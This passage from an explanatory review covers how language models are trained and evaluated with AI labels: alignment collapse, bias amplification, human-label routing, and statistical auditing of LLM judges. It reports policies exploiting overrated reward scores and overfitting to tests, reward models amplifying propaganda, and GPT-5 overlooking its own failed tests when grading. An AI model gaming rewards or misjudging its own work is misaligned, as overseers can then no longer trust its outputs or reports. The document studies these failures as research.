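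Leaving out this term can lead to a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, those responses dominate the next training set, and retraining reinforces the errors instead of correcting them.

Their correction, foresighted policy optimization, adds the steering term back. The exact version requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they use an approximation. For a reward model trained to match numerical ratings, it replaces the score with

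r̂(y) − γ · (r̂(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r̂(y)‖²

where U(y) is the response's true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how strongly training on y would change its own score. Suppose the blue-sky answer D scores 2.4 but deserves 1.8, while A scores 2.1 and deserves it. If γ times the squared gradient is 1, D's corrected score is 1.8 and A now ranks first.

True quality is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining lowered D's score from 3.0 to 2.4, the reward model had probably overrated D, and the score is likely to drop further. The correction for D is proportional to this change of −0.6. A similar calculation works for preference pairs.

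Both versions depend on accurate labels during retraining. If the labeler also overrates long answers, retraining won't lower D's score, so the correction will have nothing to detect.

The team first tested the idea on an artificial problem with a known best solution. Ordinary training approached the solution and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one substantially improved ordinary training.

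The language model experiment ran for 500 steps with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. At each step, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the highest-scoring one, using ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO. A frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in place of human annotators, labeled the pairs used to retrain the reward model. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

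| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeler's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from reward model updates, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Labeler's preferences, against estimate | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version consulted the labeler while choosing responses, so it may have done better only because it had more information than ordinary training. The version a developer could use had a small lead, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided). The corrected policies did better than the ordinary one, but the comparison doesn't show that the ordinary policy collapsed. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which is close to the limited-capacity condition that made collapse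 likely in the artificial problem.

The earlier *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives a more favorable picture of retraining. Using a gold reward model, it found that over-optimization decreased from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold model. Improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most robust procedure. It prevents the compounding that occurs when each policy builds on the previous one, but it also limited how far the policy could improve.

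Even with accurate labels, a bias can spread if the biased responses are also better. Hahm and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Tampering*, and a survey confirmed that people also preferred such responses. The reward model trained on the preference pairs scored biased responses higher, even when another model wrote them for 1,000 new prompts. Selecting responses with that reward model amplified all nine biases tested, including propaganda and product promotion. Training the next policy on the selected responses would pass the bias on.

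### Models that train on one another's data

Loops can also form between models from different developers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one link in such a loop. The FineWeb-Edu team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate web pages for educational value and trained a filter on the ratings, which therefore helped determine what text later models were trained on. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback provide a similar link.

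If people select the best outputs of a single model and the model retrains on them, theory predicts that it will gradually move toward their preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models learn from each other. In their setup, each model trains on a mixture of three kinds of data:

- real data, which stays the same
- unselected outputs from either model
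- outputs that people have selected, where the chance of picking response y from several candidates is proportional to exp(r(y))

They prove that, under certain conditions on the loss functions, both models settle at a stable point if enough of the data is real. They then ask how each model's reward at that point changes as the share of selected data increases.

A made-up example shows how selection can backfire. Suppose curators of one model's explanations favor clear, brief ones, which directly raises clarity by 1 unit and lowers detail by 1. A second model learns from those explanations and needs detail to write clearly, so it loses 1.5 units of clarity for each unit of detail lost. When the first model retrains on the second model's text, the net change in its clarity is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its explanations become less clear even though the curators selected for clarity.

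The paper's worked example reaches the same reversal of −0.5 with a pair of text and image models. With its numbers, however, the models would never settle at the stable point, because one component of any deviation changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.64 each time the influence passes around the loop. The example therefore violates the convergence condition in the theorem it is meant to illustrate, although the reversal can also occur in loops that do settle.

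Zhang and colleagues also observed the effect in experiments. In a simulation with normally distributed data, more selection for one model lowered the other model's reward when the two were strongly linked. They also trained two small image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. A color formula stood in for human preferences, favoring warm colors for one model and cool colors for the other. Half of the training data was real. Adding 2,000 selected images to each round of the warm model's training raised its share of selected data from 50% to 60%. This increased the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share.

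The language model experiment did not reproduce this result. It paired two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and trained each entirely on data from the other. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed, but it improved on the other's kind of text. The models had adapted to the inputs they received in training, and little of that carried over to their own tasks.

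## Where human labels still do the work

Several of these loops failed because no outside signal corrected the annotator. People can supply that correction, but rarely for every pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates that human labeling costs $0.67 per comparison, so labeling a dataset of 161,000 pairs would cost about $108,000. A developer who can afford only a few thousand human labels can use them to replace the annotator's least reliable labels, to retrain the annotator, or to measure how far its judgments of the policy differ from people's.

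### Sending doubtful cases to people

The simplest routing rule uses the AI rater's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater judged factual accuracy, and people judged the cases where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single person and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. The combination reached 89.3%, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall.

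The gain from routing is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Routing sends people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, so they never see its confident mistakes. It improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. If a tenth of the cases went to people, for example, a gain of 1.6 points in overall accuracy would mean that people were 16 points more accurate than the AI on those cases. In this study, the AI's accuracy fell along with its confidence, and people's accuracy fell less.

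*Hybrid Preferences* (2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels. It then searches for the mixture with the best predicted performance, rather than relying on confidence.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find doubtful labels by checking which ones a reward model fails to learn. The procedure runs as follows:

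1. An LLM judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each one, the program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's, and it sorts the pairs by this gap.
3. The sorted gaps fall steeply at first, flatten out at a bend called the elbow, and fall steeply again after a second bend, the knee. Pairs before the elbow count as reliable, and pairs after the knee as doubtful.
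4. At the far end, the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, so the program reverses the label without asking anyone. The cutoff mirrors the elbow. If the elbow is at a gap of +3, the cutoff is −3.
5. People label doubtful pairs, starting from that cutoff.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The cycle then starts again at step 2.
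7. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

Each round used human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the data, or 1% of the full dataset. In total, Xu and colleagues needed human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF (about 9,700 labels), and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries (about 6,500). At $0.67 each, the dialogue labels would cost about $6,500.

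On held-out dialogue pairs, the share of correct labels rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs achieved much less. If 25% of the AI labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of the pairs corrects only about 1.5% of all the labels.

The team then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with DPO. The table shows how often they beat the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

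| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labeled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Some of the "human" labels in this experiment came from a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained it on the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. All the experiments used the revised labels as the human answers. Another reward model can probably learn a reward model's preferences more easily than a crowd's, so real raters might not produce such large gains. With the original human labels, the dialogue policy won only 51.0% of comparisons, hardly more than with GPT-4o's labels.

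Real raters would also disagree most on the kind of pair this method sends them. If 60% of people prefer one response, even a majority of five raters picks it only 68% of the time, so some of the budget may have to be spent asking several people about the same pair.

A more serious weakness is that the method looks for labels that break the annotator's usual pattern. If the LLM judge consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, and pairs in which length decided the label are treated as reliable. A correct label for a much shorter answer may fall below the cutoff and be reversed. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the reliable end, containing less than 0.1% of the pairs. This check would reveal a serious mismatch with people's preferences but could easily miss a moderate bias.

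### Retraining the annotator

Adding human labels to the annotator's training data isn't enough if AI labels greatly outnumber them. Xu and colleagues tested this on the dialogue data, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels. After five rounds without any human labels, the reward model's accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or removing the doubtful AI labels brought it to 75.8%. The full method, which does both, reached 87.7%. Repeating human labels eight times instead of four worked less well, probably because the reward model began to memorize them.

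Earlier experiments suggest that an annotator should be accurate on the policy's current responses, so new human labels are most useful on recent ones. These labels also give the retrained annotator a source of correction that the policy doesn't control, although retraining alone may not prevent alignment collapse.

A developer can't test an AI annotator on the same human labels used to retrain it. The annotator will match those labels more often than it matches people's labels on new pairs, so the developer needs to set some human labels aside from the start.

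### Choosing informative comparisons

Even when it is unclear which response in a pair is better, the policy can learn almost nothing from the label, as when the two responses are paraphrases of the same answer. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by how much the policy could learn from their labels. Generating responses is cheap compared with human labeling, so they generate a large pool and then select which pairs to have labeled.

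Let g be the gradient of a pair's implicit reward gap with respect to the policy's weights. A label on that pair can move the policy in the direction of g, which is close to zero when the pair's two responses are paraphrases. The average of g·gᵀ over the selected pairs is a matrix, Σ, that measures how well the selection covers each direction. A second matrix, I, measures how much the policy's output changes when its weights move in each direction.

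With n labels, the DPO policy falls short of the ideal policy on the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

trace(I · Σ⁻¹) / n

No other method of learning from the same comparisons can improve on this by more than a constant factor, on average over the possible preferences. The best selection therefore minimizes the trace. Computing the trace exactly would require the ideal policy, so Han and colleagues use the reference model instead.

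Suppose that each pair can train the policy on either accuracy or brevity, and that errors in accuracy matter nine times as much as errors in brevity. If a share s of the labels goes to accuracy, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). The minimum is 16, with three-quarters of the labels on accuracy. An even split gives 20, so it needs 25% more labels for the same guarantee. Putting only a tenth of the labels on accuracy gives 91.

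In simulations, the selection based on the reference model did almost as well as selection based on the ideal policy. Picking responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model did poorly, although that is roughly what developers do when they sample two responses and label them.

The tests with language models were less demanding. With GPT-2 Large and 175 comparisons of film reviews, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than choosing pairs arbitrarily. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the dialogue dataset, it again did better than arbitrary choice, as judged by GPT-4.1. However, the budgets reported in detail were 50% and 60% of all 160,800 pairs. These experiments don't show how the method compares with routing by confidence, or how much it helps when people can label only a few percent of the data.

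### Auditing the result

Suppose a developer compares a trained policy with its starting model on 10,000 prompts, and an LLM judge prefers the trained policy's response 62% of the time. The sampling error is only about one point in either direction, but the judge's bias could be much larger. To measure the bias, people compare a random 400 of the same pairs. The judge prefers the trained policy in 63% of these pairs, and people prefer it in 55%.

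Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), combine the two kinds of label. For a win rate, the estimate is

average AI label on all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the audited pairs

In the example, this is 62% + (55% − 63%) = 54%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is.

The human average of 55% is unbiased too, so the AI labels are useful only if they reduce the uncertainty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in simplified form is

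p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here N is the number of pairs with only an AI label, p is the judge's win rate, and n is the number of audited pairs. The share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with people is d, and the amount by which it overstates the win rate is b. With thousands of AI labels, the first term is tiny and the size of the audit determines nearly all the uncertainty.

A tuned version, PPI++, gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative:

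human average + λ · (AI average on all pairs − AI average on the audited pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the best λ in the example is about 0.6 and the estimate is 54.4%. The table shows the 95% margin of error for audits of different sizes.

| Audited pairs | Human labels only | Original correction | Tuned correction |
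|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±8.7 | ±7.8 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 | ±2.4 | ±2.0 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many human labels. With 400 human labels, the developer can barely conclude that people prefer the trained policy. Combined with the AI labels, those 400 are about as informative as 600 human labels alone.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the savings can't be much larger in many important cases. If the judge's labels are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels. A win rate of 55% with 80% agreement doesn't meet this condition. Even so, the gain stayed below a factor of two for every model when GPT-4 judged MT-Bench comparisons, and Dorner and colleagues note that earlier applications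 rarely gained more than 50%.

High agreement can't replace an audit. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, its win rate can still be off by up to 15 points, because all the disagreements may favor the same side.

A weak judge can make the original correction worse than using human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimates the win rate of an older GPT-4 model, which won about 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2's labels matched the human labels on 68% of comparisons. If that rate holds for the GPT-4 model's comparisons, d − b² is at least 0.216, compared with 0.182 for human labels alone. The tuned version avoids this problem by lowering λ.

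The correction can also work when people label smaller units than the final measure uses. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people rate single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

### Why the audit must be random

The correction is accurate only if the audited pairs are typical of the rest. Suppose that in a fifth of the 10,000 comparisons, the trained policy's response is much longer and the judge overstates its win rate by 30 points. In the others, the judge overstates it by 2.5 points, so the average overstatement is 8 points. Auditing only the first group would give a corrected win rate of 32%, while auditing only the second would give 59.5%.

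Human labels from routing or active selection have this problem because the developer picked those pairs for being unusual. Developers can audit suspicious pairs more heavily as long as they know the selection probabilities and correct the estimate for them. If the pairs with a large length difference make up 20% of the data but 60% of the audit, each should count one-third as much as it would in a simple random sample, and each of the others twice as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting when the labeled and unlabeled data come from different distributions.

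### Why one audit isn't enough

A correction measured on one model's responses may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows the lead that two judges gave Gemma, with and without correction.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
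|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judgments | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections (PPI++) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The formula divides by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any mismatch between the two models. Correcting each model separately put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, so it didn't fully make up for a poor judge. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, the size of the audit, and whether the models share a correction.

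Successive versions of one policy are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's errors may change less between them. But if the same judge also labels the training pairs, training favors the kinds of responses the judge overrates, and the bias is likely to grow. Suppose the judge's win rate for the next version rises from 62% to 70%. With the old correction of −8 points, the policy appears to have improved from 54% to 62%. If a new audit shows that the judge now overstates the win rate by 20 points, the true win rate is about 50%, and the policy has lost its advantage over the starting model.

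### When people are poor judges

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as ground truth. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses, which can differ from how often those responses are better. If raters like flattery, the corrected win rate will reflect that preference.

On some tasks, changing AI labels to match human ones could make them less accurate. In the factuality study, the AI rater was wrong on 12.3% of cases and the human majority on 19.4%. If the ratings are yes or no and the errors are independent, the AI is right in about 63% of the cases where the two disagree. An audit that treats the human majority as correct would count these correct AI ratings as mistakes.

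Part of the problem is annotators' effort, which payment can influence. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to reward annotators in a model where the company checks n labels but can't observe care directly. The company's loss relative to perfect monitoring shrinks at a rate of 1/n when pay rises in proportion to measured quality, but only at 1/√(n log n) when annotators get a single bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss to a quarter of its earlier level with proportional pay and to about 44% with the bonus.

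But paying annotators doesn't give them knowledge they lack. A developer may need a small number of expert labels to correct a larger set of ordinary ones, and can use the same method to do so. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limits also apply to crowdworkers, so if the crowd is less accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can at most double the value of the expert ones. For questions on which experts also disagree, such as the value of a research proposal, no audit can provide a single correct answer.

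### Checks that need no opinion

A program can check some responses without asking anyone for a preference, by running code against tests, comparing a math answer with a known solution, counting words or verifying a formal proof. Passing responses become the chosen ones and failing responses the rejected ones. These checks can also expose an annotator's bias, as they did when GPT-5 overlooked failed tests in its own programs. Because the checks are easy to repeat, a developer can save human labels for whatever they don't cover.

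Each check covers only what it was built to measure. Tests can miss a bug that appears only on inputs nobody thought to include, and a policy trained on them may learn to handle only the tested cases. Checking a final answer can miss faulty reasoning that led to it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the original question.

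When both responses pass, the check produces no label, even though two working programs can differ greatly in how easy they are to read and maintain. For the blue-sky prompt, a program could enforce a 60-word limit, which would exclude the long answer D and the endlessly repetitive H. But the false claim that the sky reflects the sea would pass, as would the accurate answer that is too technical for a seven-year-old.
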